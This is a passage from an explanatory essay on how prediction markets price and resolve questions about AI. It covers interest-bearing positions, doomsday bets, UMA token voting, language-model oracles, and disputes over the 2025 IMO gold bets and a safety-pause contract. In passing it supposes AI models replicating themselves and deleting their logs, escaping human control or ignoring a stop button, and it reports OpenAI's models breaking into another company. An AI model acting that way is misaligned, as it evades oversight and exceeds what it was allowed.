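There is little direct evidence on how well interest works, because few long markets have closed since the exchanges introduced it. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, used simulated traders instead. Ten copies of a language model, GPT-5.2, each received $10,000 and some private evidence about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and could put any money they had not bet into a safe asset or a risky one. The event was four days away in some sessions and two years away in others.

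The longer wait reduced price accuracy by only 0.72 percentage points, while a version of Antweiler's model had predicted about 6. Interest removed 83% of that effect. It also raised the share of their wealth that traders held in the market from 17% to 62%, close to the 75% in the four-day version.

Maresca's conclusion that earlier work may have overstated the problem seems too strong for AI incidents. The simulated traders were given their evidence and had to consider the market in every round, while real traders would first have to decide that the research was worth doing. The increase in participation is probably the more important result, since the main problem with neglected questions is a lack of traders.

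Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than ordinary ones do on Polymarket. Interest should have this effect, though the exchanges differ in many other ways. They have better evidence for another remedy, available on some Polymarket questions with several answers, only one of which can be right. On these, a trader can exchange a set of NO shares for cash before the question resolves. Suppose a question asks whether the first outbreak will come in 2027, in 2028, in 2029, or later if at all. NO shares on the first three answers must together pay at least $2, so the exchange can release $2 at once and leave the trader with a YES share on the fourth. If D is 0.889, near-certain NO shares would then cost about 96 cents each on average instead of 89. A replication question on Polymarket should therefore ask about separate years rather than list overlapping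 deadlines.

Play money also has a time value. After Manifold changed its borrowing rules (*New financial system*, 2026), one heavy user said he had raised his minimum edge for placing a bet from 1.8% to 4% because free loans had become harder to get. Manifold briefly paid 5% interest on bets but stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, a blog post in favour of interest, shows why loans are a weaker remedy. In its example, a trader bets 100 mana on a fair coin that will be flipped in a week, and she values mana 1% less for each day she has to wait. The bet costs her 6.8 mana in today's terms. If Manifold lends back 1% of the outstanding stake each day, the bet still costs her 6.6 mana, because she has to repay the loans at the end. If Manifold instead pays 1% a day in interest, the bet costs her only 0.07 mana.

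Together, these adjustments mean that some prices give little information about the chance of an outbreak. For example, a replication contract on a real-money exchange might cost 15 cents, have three years to run and pay no interest. A trader who puts the chance of a YES resolution anywhere between 4.4% and 16.9% would have no reason to trade. If d is 0.6 and f is 0.05, that range implies a chance of an outbreak between zero and 22%. If the contract paid 3.5% interest, the implied chance of an outbreak would be between 16% and 19%. Both outbreak ranges assume that d and f are known, but they are usually guesses.

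### Bets that nobody could collect

A YES contract is also worth less if the event itself might prevent payment. If one outbreak in ten would leave the exchange unable to pay, a trader who thinks a proved outbreak is 30% likely should offer at most 27 cents. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody could collect on YES. NO pays whenever the buyer survives to spend the money, so even someone who is 99% sure of extinction would make more money by buying NO.

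If everyone traded for profit, the price of extinction would therefore be close to zero whatever they believed. Any higher price comes from people who buy YES to express an opinion, so such markets work as polls. Scored forecasts have the same problem. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) collects forecasts of when the last human will die in that case. In February 2025 its 66 forecasters' median answer was 2046. The forecasts may be sincere, but the scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to be, because nobody will be alive to receive a score if the condition is met.

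Paying in advance gets around this. The person who expects the world to survive pays now, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum later if the world is still there. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) describes such a bet with Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human values has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

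Let p be the chance that the world ends and r the yearly interest rate after inflation. The bet is fair when the money Caplan gives up, with 13 years of interest, equals what he can expect to get back:

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p)

Without interest, the break-even chance of doom, p, is 50%. At 2% interest, $100 would have grown to about $129, and p is 35%. At 5.5%, the $100 would have doubled anyway, and p is zero. Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks the chance of doom is above p, and Caplan expects to gain if he thinks it is below. *Betting on bad futures*, another post on this kind of bet, divides the repayment into the original money, interest and a penalty for being wrong. At 2%, the $200 consists of $100, $29 of interest and a penalty of $71.

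Scott Sumner, also an economist, objected in the comments on Caplan's post that this is simply a loan, since a borrower doesn't have to repay his mortgage if the world ends either. If Yudkowsky could borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation, an ordinary loan would suit him better than the bet, whether he thought the chance of doom was 1% or 90%, because doom would cancel either debt. If he couldn't, the bet might attract him simply as a cheap loan. His choice between them therefore reflects how easily he can borrow and doesn't reveal how likely he thinks doom is. Caplan himself called it mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

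The same argument applies to a public market in prepaid bets. Government bonds also pay only if the world survives, so traders would keep the price of a prepaid bet close to that of an inflation-protected bond maturing on the same date, after allowing for the risk of default. If many investors came to expect doom, they would want to spend more and save less, and interest rates in general would rise, so observers would learn little about those fears from the bet that they couldn't learn from bonds.

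Sumner acknowledged that a public bet has a different purpose, to put two well-known people on record. But this bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky thought doom was at least 35% likely. He explained in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, and that he had jokingly wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part".

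Other readers doubted that Caplan would be paid. One thought the main risk was that somebody would forget the bet or not bother to settle it. If Caplan thinks he has an 80% chance of collecting if the world survives, and could earn 2% elsewhere, he breaks even at a 19% chance of doom instead of 35%. Requiring the pessimist to set aside $200 as a guarantee would defeat his purpose in betting, because the $100 is useful to him only if he spends it before the end, and the guarantee would leave him with less to spend than before. The arrangement works for small sums between people who care about their reputations, but another commenter pointed out that small sums are a weak test of sincerity.

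*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second taker, Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid him $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. The money doubles in under four years, so Colbourn is in effect borrowing at no less than 19% a year above inflation. At 2% interest, the break-even chance of doom is at least 46%. Few people would accept such terms just for the cash, so this bet is better evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's, unless Colbourn could not borrow elsewhere or was paying for publicity.

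Caplan also argues that people who really expected doom would borrow as much as they could and enjoy their last years. This holds only for someone who is almost certain of doom. A person who thinks doom is 35% likely has, by her own estimate, a 65% chance of having to repay everything, which could ruin her.

One of Caplan's readers described a different kind of bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, he gains on average if the chance of this outcome is above 1%. The winner can always collect. The two sides disagree about whether such an AI would be fatal, so the bet tests one of the main reasons for expecting extinction, though it cannot measure the chance of extinction itself.

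### Markets that settle themselves

Some researchers have proposed paying traders without waiting for the event. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, point out that an ordinary market is no use when the outcome is too far away or the question is what would have happened in other circumstances. A self-resolving market instead pays traders according to something inside the market, such as its final price.

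The danger is that a trader who can move the final price can decide who wins. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a blog post, notes that in an ordinary market other traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price, because the truth eventually comes out. If only the final price counts, they can't be sure of that profit.

The post discusses a more careful design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen. Forecasters report probabilities one after another, and the market closes at a random moment. The market then scores most of the earlier forecasts against the last one instead of the true outcome. The score is logarithmic, so each forecaster does best by predicting the last forecast. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and may have new information, so an honest estimate is the best prediction, as long as the others are honest too. If M of the N forecasters are manipulators,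 the chance that one of them comes last is M/N, so two manipulators among 20 forecasters would have a 10% chance of rigging the result.

In Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, each person answers yes or no and then buys or sells one unit of an asset that pays according to the share of the whole group who answer yes. Its price is the share that everyone expected beforehand. If that was 30% and someone's own research points to yes, she has reason to think that other people's research will too, so she should expect a share above 30% and buy. Someone whose research points to no should sell.

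These designs could help when nobody can prove whether a model replicated itself. If the agents have deleted their logs, an ordinary contract resolves NO or is split, however strong the circumstantial evidence. A self-resolving contract would pay according to what informed people finally concluded from that evidence, so d would no longer limit the price. But the forecasters are predicting each other, and if they all expect the last person to repeat the current figure, repeating it pays as well as doing research. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* suggests that honesty is a safer assumption when there is at least some chance that the contract will be settled by the true answer, as there would be if investigators might still recover the logs.

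The post also considers a self-resolving market on whether AI will destroy humanity. Such a market could work if evidence builds up gradually, for example on how fast AI is improving and how far the leading system is ahead of its rivals. Traders would then have a reason to predict what better-informed traders will think in a few years, and could be paid before any catastrophe. But they would gain nothing by warning of a catastrophe that comes without new evidence beforehand, because no forecasters would be left to agree with them. The price would therefore leave out the risk of sudden disasters and be too low.

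## How a disputed outcome is decided

A trader pricing an incident contract has to estimate how likely the question is to be resolved wrongly, which depends on who resolves it. The person, company or voting procedure that determines the outcome for a market is called an oracle. On Polymarket, people who hold a particular cryptocurrency make the final decision. Kalshi leaves the decision to its staff, Metaculus to its administrators and Manifold to whoever wrote the question.

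### From a proposal to a vote

Polymarket sends most of its questions to UMA, a separate project with its own token. UMA's oracle is "optimistic", meaning that the first answer anyone proposes stands unless somebody objects. Polymarket describes these steps:

1. Proposal. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, typically $750. If the answer stands, the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward, usually $5 according to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* A proposer who is wrong, or too early, loses the whole deposit.
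2. Challenge. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the answer is final.
3. Second round. The first dispute does not lead to a vote. It cancels the proposal, and somebody has to make a new one, which others can challenge in turn.
4. Debate. If somebody disputes the second proposal as well, both sides have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence on UMA's Discord server.
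5. Vote. UMA's token holders vote over about two days. A question that goes this far takes four to six days in all.

UMA divides the vote into two 24-hour periods. Token holders submit encrypted votes in the first and reveal them in the second, so nobody can copy another holder's vote. Each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the holder has staked, or locked into the voting system. According to Polymarket Guide, a 2025 handbook for traders, the winning answer needs at least 5 million tokens and more than 65% of the tokens voted. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, when the current system began, a voter lost about 0.1% of her stake for missing a vote or choosing an answer that didn't win.

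Voters can answer YES, NO, an even split that pays both sides 50 cents, or "too early", which leaves the question open. In early December 2026, a dispute arose over a contract on whether Bitcoin will move by December 31 in wallets thought to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, its anonymous inventor. Challengers had disputed two YES proposals and the question had gone to final review, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*. If the voters find that nothing has happened yet, they can answer "too early", and the contract can stay open for the rest of the month.

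Polymarket can also clarify a question's rules while people are trading, as long as it does not change the question's "fundamental intent". In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed Polymarket's resolutions from public blockchain records up to November 30, 2025, and found 1,549 official clarifications on 1,350 questions. Most came after Polymarket set up the question but before anyone proposed an answer, so traders could already have bought contracts under the old wording. The software lets administrators pause a question or, after a safety period, resolve it manually. Nechepurenko found only 17 events in which they paused or flagged a question, and ten other administrative events.

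### Staff, administrators and question writers

Kalshi's operations staff check each outcome against sources named in the rules, such as official statistics or league results. They pass ambiguous cases to an Outcome Review Committee, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). The process is usually quick, and everyone knows which company is responsible. But traders have to trust that company, and if they lose a dispute, they have little recourse other than going to a regulator or a court.

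Professional staff can still reach a decision that many traders dislike. Kalshi ran a market on how many people watched the Oscars in March 2025 and promised to resolve it when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published a number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Astral Codex Ten reports that Kalshi used the first number, so traders who had correctly predicted the size of the audience lost.

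Metaculus' administrators can void a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or as "annulled" if the question itself was flawed. Either way, nobody receives a score. Since no money changes hands, the administrators can also wait for better evidence without delaying anyone's payout. The creator of a Manifold question may know the subject better than any exchange's staff, but may also hold shares in it.

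| Site | Who decides first | Who can overrule them | If the answer stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Whoever proposes an answer | UMA token holders, after two disputes | Each side gets 50 cents |
| Kalshi | Operations staff | Outcome Review Committee | Refunds, in at least one case |
| Metaculus | Administrators | Administrators | No scores |
| Manifold | The question's creator | Moderators | The creator can void it or choose a percentage |

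Rahman and colleagues trace the choice between voters and named judges to two designs from 2014, which predate all of these exchanges' current systems. Truthcoin relied on a vote in which people on the losing side forfeited some of their stake, while a design from Princeton relied on arbiters that traders had agreed to trust.

### How often people object

Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or 1%. Of these disputes, 253 came in a second round, so fewer than two proposals in a thousand went to a vote. In April 2026, Jia and colleagues counted 2,358 disputed markets, under 1% of those settled through UMA. By September 1, their data contained 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 proposals, or 0.2%.

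The dispute rate has fallen because Polymarket has added so many routine markets, even though the number of disputes has risen. Well before the end of 2026, traders had disputed more than 1,150 markets that year, more than in all of 2025, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Among the markets that Jia and colleagues sorted by topic, about 357,000 were on sport and 243,000 on cryptocurrency, compared with 47,000 on politics and 20,000 on science. Anyone can look up a final score or the price of Bitcoin. Suppose 95% of markets were this easy to check and traders disputed one in a thousand of them. An overall dispute rate of 0.2% would then mean a rate of 2.1% for the other markets.

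An overall dispute rate would understate the risk for incident questions, because most of them resolve NO without objection. Suppose that in 90 of 100 questions on possible AI incidents, nothing resembling the incident happens, somebody proposes NO and nobody objects. If traders dispute five of the other ten, the dispute rate is 5% overall but 50% when something has happened. The second figure is the relevant one for a trader who buys YES, since she can win only if something happens.

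The count of disputes also leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged, and nobody can challenge an answer once the two hours are over. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* explains how a market on a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers resolved wrongly, and describes the system as quick and efficient "assuming someone is available to dispute any incorrect proposals".

Traders in a small market may have too little at stake to challenge a wrong answer. Suppose somebody wrongly proposes NO on a replication question, and a trader holds 100 YES contracts. A successful challenge would earn her $100, while a failed one would cost her the $750 deposit. Ignoring any reward for a successful challenge, she should object only if she is at least 88% sure of winning. With 5,000 contracts, she would need to be only 13% sure.

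Proposers have little reason to study a hard question either. In November 2025, one address made 45% of the proposals on the newest version of Polymarket's contracts, and five addresses made 71%. Their work seems good on average. Nechepurenko found that, among questions that had settled, 99.9% of that month's first proposals matched the final settlement. However, a $5 reward is enough pay for checking a scoreboard but too little for spending an evening reading a security company's report.

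### Three disputes outside AI

Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a very large amount of Bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. The Defiant puts the market at $85 million. Strategy did sell some in May, but the public learned of it only after the deadline. Traders agreed on these facts but disputed whether the deadline applied to the sale or to its confirmation. A careful question writer can settle that in advance, as the model replication question does. Late disclosure was unusual for a company selling Bitcoin, but it would be normal for an AI incident.

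At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage during another artist's show, and traders argued about whether this was a "performance". Of the two large exchanges, Polymarket decided that it was, while Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

A split like this can hurt even a trader who has no opinion on the event. Suppose she buys YES on Kalshi for 40 cents and NO on Polymarket for 55 cents, paying 95 cents for a pair that should pay $1 whatever happens. If Kalshi returns her 40 cents and Polymarket resolves YES, she loses the other 55. Traders who buy both sides in this way normally keep the two exchanges' prices close. Fewer will risk it on an AI incident, where the exchanges are more likely to disagree, so a price gap may reflect differences in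 how the exchanges decide outcomes rather than in what traders believe about AI.

The third case is a Polymarket contract from January 2026 on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would be out of power by the end of the month. The price was about 20% during mass protests, and most buyers were presumably betting that the protests would bring him down. But the contract also paid YES if he "is prevented from fulfilling his duties". Astral Codex Ten asked whether that would include missing a meeting because he was stuck in a lift for half an hour. A more realistic problem would arise if he spent two weeks in hospital, or hid in a bunker during air strikes but still gave orders. On a literal reading, he might then count as out of power even though he was plainly still in charge.

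A judge who follows the intent instead has to work out what it was. For example, a leader who dies has left power, but an exchange might mean to exclude death because it does not want to reward people for predicting an assassination. US regulators already look unfavourably on bets about war, according to Astral Codex Ten. Bloomberg Law reports that by early March, traders on both exchanges were angry about how the exchanges had handled their Iran markets, though their complaints differed. The same conflict between wording and intent could arise if a contract on an AI "escaping human control" had to be decided on the case of a chatbot that ignored a stop button for a minute.

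Traders can keep betting during a dispute. Jia and colleagues found that trading in disputed markets typically resumed within an hour of the dispute and was busiest about seven hours after it. By then, the price is largely a forecast of what the judges will decide. A replication contract might trade at 70 cents during a dispute even if all the traders agree about what the model did, because they are unsure how the vote will go.

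### Whether token holders can buy the result

People who vote on Polymarket's disputes often bet there too. In May 2026, a Wall Street Journal investigation linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) also reports that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract. In most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes, according to The Defiant. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* describes a similar concentration.

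These figures do not measure how often a biased vote changed a result. A dispute counts toward the one in five if even one voter had a small stake in the outcome, and that vote may not have affected the result. The true share of such disputes is probably higher, though, because the Journal could find only links visible in blockchain records, and a careful voter would bet from a separate wallet.

The penalty for voting against the majority is too small to deter somebody with a large bet. Suppose a voter has $1 million in staked tokens and will receive $10,000 if the market resolves YES, but the evidence favours NO. If he votes YES and ends up in the minority, he loses about $1,000. He still gains on average if his vote raises the chance of a YES result by more than ten percentage points, which it might if he has enough tokens.

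UMA's defenders rely more on the token's value. Token holders lose money if people stop trusting the oracle, so the largest voters have the most to lose from a crooked decision. Suppose an attacker buys $10 million of tokens and forces through a false answer, and the token's price then falls by 20%. He loses $2 million on his tokens, so he profits only if he makes more than that on the contract. This protects small markets well but is a poor defence for very large ones, and Polymarket has had several of those. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement amounted to "permanent" peace. Headline figures like this usually count every trade, so the sum that depends on the vote is smaller, but it can still be far more than $2 million. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, citing a friend who had tried voting,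 complained that control of the vote costs much less than the sums it decides.

As in a self-resolving market, voters may try to predict each other's votes instead of working out the right answer. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the right answer is YES but thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will vote NO. She then expects a 70% chance of a penalty if she votes YES and a 30% chance if she votes NO, so she should vote NO. If enough voters reason this way, they can settle on an answer that few of them believe.

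UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* argues that voters who cannot coordinate are most likely to converge on the truth, because it is the one answer they can all find independently, so votes stay secret until voting ends. Astral Codex Ten adds that when an attacker votes for a false answer, bystanders can profit by voting for the truth if they expect others to do the same, because the losing side's penalties go to the winners.

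Voting works when the truth is easy to find, but less well when voters have two plausible answers and look for a hint about which one others will choose. In 2025, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. The Defiant puts the market at $237 million. He wore a jacket that most news organisations at first declined to call a suit, and the voters ruled that it wasn't one. When he wore similar outfits later, journalists began to call them suits. Voters then had to choose between their own precedent and the news reports that the rules required them to follow. They changed sides several times before settling on NO.

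Secret ballots also do little to stop coordination, because people argue publicly on Discord before the vote and Polymarket can publish its own opinion. The best-known failure came in March 2025, in a market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. No final agreement existed, but holders of YES contracts wanted the market to resolve in their favour. According to Astral Codex Ten, they waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then flooded the discussion with arguments for YES. Two minutes before voting closed, a Polymarket employee announced that the answer should be NO. Voters almost always follow such announcements, but this one came too late. Polymarket then switched its opinion to YES, and 99% of the final vote was for YES.

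*Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, a news report on the same market, instead blames a single token holder who had become one of UMA's five largest stakers. Both accounts could be true, since a large holder could have started the movement and smaller voters joined it. Either way, the final 99% majority was not evidence that the answer was right. Astral Codex Ten considers this the only real failure among the disputes it reviewed, and the others honest disagreements over ambiguous rules.

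UMA's main reforms concern the earlier steps. A newer version of its oracle, which Polymarket has used since August 2025, can limit proposals to approved people, although Polymarket's instructions still invite anyone to propose. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes further software that gives UMA more control over each request, including the deposit size and the length of the challenge period. Larger deposits and longer challenge periods could suit large or complicated questions. But these changes mostly prevent careless proposals. Votes are still weighted by tokens, and people can still vote on their own bets.

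### Language models as judges

A language model could read the rules and the news for less than a cent and would have no bet on the outcome. Kota reports that Chainlink Labs, which builds oracles, tested a single model that correctly resolved 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% to 85% of politics and cryptocurrency questions. UMA's system, OOTruthBot, is right about 90% of the time and costs about half a cent per question.

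Kota then tested whether several models would do better together. He gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B the same search results for each of 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved, and asked them to decide what had happened. Answering NO every time would have been right 59% of the time. The best single model, DeepSeek, was right 82.4% of the time. When all three answered separately and Kota weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose only to 83.4%.

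Voting helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The actual result was eight points lower. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical mistakes.

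When the models debated, their accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of every model working alone. Each gave an answer with its reasoning, read the others' answers and could then change its own. Kota attributes the drop to models abandoning correct answers after reading confident wrong ones. The public debate before a UMA vote carries a similar risk for human voters.

He proposes using the models only when all three agree with high confidence, and having people decide the rest. The models agreed in this way on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. If they were right on 83.4% of all the questions, they were right on only about 71% of the others, which are the harder cases for which an exchange most needs a judge.

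The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones would probably do better. Some of the apparent errors may also be Kalshi's, since Kota treats Kalshi's decisions as the correct answers. For example, a model that gave the true audience figure for the Oscars would have been marked wrong. Better models will not remove that problem, because people can disagree about what "performance" or "permanent" means even when they have all the facts.

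### When the disputed event involves an AI

Token holders would have only days to decide whether an AI had replicated, but investigators might need weeks. If somebody proposed NO before the investigation ended, token holders could reasonably accept it unless the rules required them to wait, and nobody could reopen the question later.

Token holders who vote on a disputed outcome can judge only public evidence. If the best evidence is in the developer's private logs, they would have to choose between the company's denial and an outside researcher's blog post. Kalshi's committee could ask to see the logs in confidence and take longer to review them. But traders would then have to accept a decision they could not check, from an exchange that might prefer to issue refunds.

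A language model would also have a conflict of interest if the question concerned its own developer. Even a fair ruling by Claude on whether Claude had escaped would not convince traders who had lost money. Using several companies' models would spread the conflict of interest, but the models might still make the same errors. In Kota's test, all three read the same search results. If those results had come from one misleading press release, the models could have agreed confidently on the wrong answer, and his rule would not have sent the question to a person. Only ten of his 1,189 questions were about science and technology, so the test also provides very little evidence of how models would handle a technical dispute.

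Someone with money at stake could also plant evidence. When Polymarket ran a $44 million market in 2024 on whom a television documentary would name as Satoshi Nakamoto, people circulated a fake leaked email and fake closing credits. Rahman and colleagues found that the fakes hardly moved the price, but traders had to ignore them for only a few days, until the film aired. A dispute over an AI worm might never be settled so clearly.

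These problems are a reason to prefer a named arbiter and a longer timetable, as in the model replication question, to a token vote or an automated judge. A question writer who wants Polymarket's larger pool of traders can still get expert judgment by making the contract depend on a published finding from a named body. Token holders would then only have to check whether the finding exists and what it concludes.

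## Three AI questions whose outcome could be argued

Even a careful judge has to apply rules written in advance to events that don't fit them neatly. Traders had already spent months arguing about which conditions counted when two AI systems reached a gold-medal score in a mathematics contest in 2025. When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, it was unclear how small a pause could be and still count. After OpenAI's models broke into another company that July, OpenAI held most of the evidence.

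### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students. On each of two days, they get four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed how soon an AI could win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of that happening by the 2025 olympiad at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

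They staked reputation instead of money, and Christiano calculated how much each could gain. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. These are the differences between their logarithmic scores, equivalent to 100 and 13 points on Metaculus' scale. Christiano later agreed with a commenter that readers should not change their opinion of either man by that much, since neither had thought hard about the question.

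Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* is based on the disagreement. It resolves YES if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. About 2,900 people had traded on it by July 2025, and the price just before that month's contest was 45%.

The two forecasts described slightly different events. Christiano's was about an AI built before the olympiad it entered. Yudkowsky had noticed that the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems, required developers to release their AI publicly before the first day. He did not want to lose because of that requirement, so he restated his forecast as "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Under that wording, a company could attempt the July problems in December, when solutions had been online for months and its model might have trained on them.

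One trader on Manifold called the late deadline "nuts" for this reason, and added that the rule favoured YES because only one of the two men had to agree. If each had a 30% chance of accepting a doubtful result, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept it was 1 − 0.7², or 51%. A rival market avoided much of the problem by requiring reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest.

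Other traders on Manifold argued about whether solving old problems should count. One thought that if OpenAI's o3-mini could get gold on the 2024 paper without having seen it, the two men should settle the bet at once. Eric Neyman replied that this would not count, because o3-mini did not exist before the 2024 olympiad. Christiano agreed and said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. When somebody asked Yudkowsky about unclear cases, he answered there that he expected he and Christiano would work out who had won, and he hoped they would write it up.

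Before the contest, Christiano said he would concede if there was a credible announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold, within the students' time limit. "Built" meant that the software and computers existed and somebody had already chosen which system to enter. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, but a single system could write many proofs and select one to submit. If the company made its attempt within a week, he would assume it had not adjusted the system after a failure. If it would not reveal the running time of a system that seemed to need enormous computing power, he would assume the system had exceeded the time limit.

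Christiano also wrote that he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on a late attempt, but that the claim would not be crazy and the market would then probably resolve YES. Traders therefore had to account for Yudkowsky's reading of the question as well as Christiano's, and only Christiano had explained his in detail.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, and both kept to the students' time limits. Google had entered through an arrangement with the organisers, and the IMO's president confirmed its score. OpenAI had worked on its own, and three former medallists graded each of its proofs and had to agree on the marks.

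The mathematician Terence Tao gave the best reasons for doubt. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions in an easier form, lets all six students work together, or hands in only their best answers. If they still fail, the leader withdraws the team and nobody hears about it. Students who would not reliably win bronze under exam conditions might then reach gold. Tao declined to comment on any AI result unless the company had disclosed its method in advance.

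Most of these objections matter less for the bet than for a comparison between AI systems and students. Christiano's conditions already covered extra time and rewritten questions, and they allowed one system to choose among its own answers. Unreported failures at other companies would not matter, because the bet needed only one success. It would matter if OpenAI had made many attempts and reported only one, and outsiders had only the company's word that this had not happened. Google gave its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, but Christiano had ruled out only changes made after seeing the new problems.

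A judge applying Christiano's conditions should therefore decide YES, and Google's result is enough without OpenAI's. The IMO's graders had marked the proofs, the five solutions were complete, and the announcement came within days. Yudkowsky's looser wording leads to the same answer, so the dispute over timing didn't affect the outcome, though it would have if the first gold-medal score had come in November.

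After OpenAI's announcement, which came before Google's, a commenter on Christiano's post reported that the market had jumped to 93%. The commenter thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Public copies of the market do not show its final resolution. Some, including Manifold's version with cash prizes, are labeled "resolved Dec 9", but that date is from before the 2025 olympiad, so the label does not reflect the olympiad's result.

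A contract can clearly resolve YES and still be less informative than its title suggests. Christiano was right about the hardest problem, which under the procedure he had fixed in advance was the sixth, a combinatorics problem that neither company's system could solve. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the other five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, so the medals revealed little about progress. Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, but that he would change his mind less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems.

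Similar contracts on the same contest resolved NO. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) did so on July 29 because both successful models were internal. One trader objected that researchers had since obtained five correct solutions from a public Google model. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled its answers repeatedly, when the solutions were already public. If the same prompts earned gold or nearly gold at the 2026 olympiad, he offered to pay YES bettors double the winnings they had missed.

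Polymarket's version had a title similar to Manifold's and about $1 million in volume. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, it would resolve YES only if one of two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate prize for AI mathematics, showed that an AI had won. A closed model could not win the Grand Challenge, whatever its score. Late trades priced YES at a tenth of a cent. Someone who correctly predicted a gold-medal score could have lost their whole stake on Polymarket by overlooking the list of sources.

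The time limit excluded other entrants as well. A trader's summary on Manifold's *Will an AI get bronze or silver (but not gold)* lists Harmonic, a mathematics company that claimed gold but took longer than four and a half hours on some problems, and ByteDance, which claimed silver after three days. Another trader found Chinese reports that Huawei's system had scored 34, one point short of gold. If Google and OpenAI had stayed out, judges would have had to decide whether Harmonic's extra time mattered.

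### A pause for safety reasons

Kalshi's contract on a safety pause, *AIPAUSE*, has a short but very broad rule. It pays YES if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind "have paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, "for safety reasons". The full terms set no minimum length for the pause and expressly include one that covers only models above a certain size. They list releases from the four companies and reporting by The New York Times as sources.

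Many traders would have seen only a summary of the terms. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a page from a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the contract, gives The New York Times as the only source. The difference matters if a company announces a pause on its own blog and the newspaper doesn't cover it or attributes it to something other than safety. A trader who relied on the summary might sell YES because no article had appeared, even though the company's post would be enough under the full terms.

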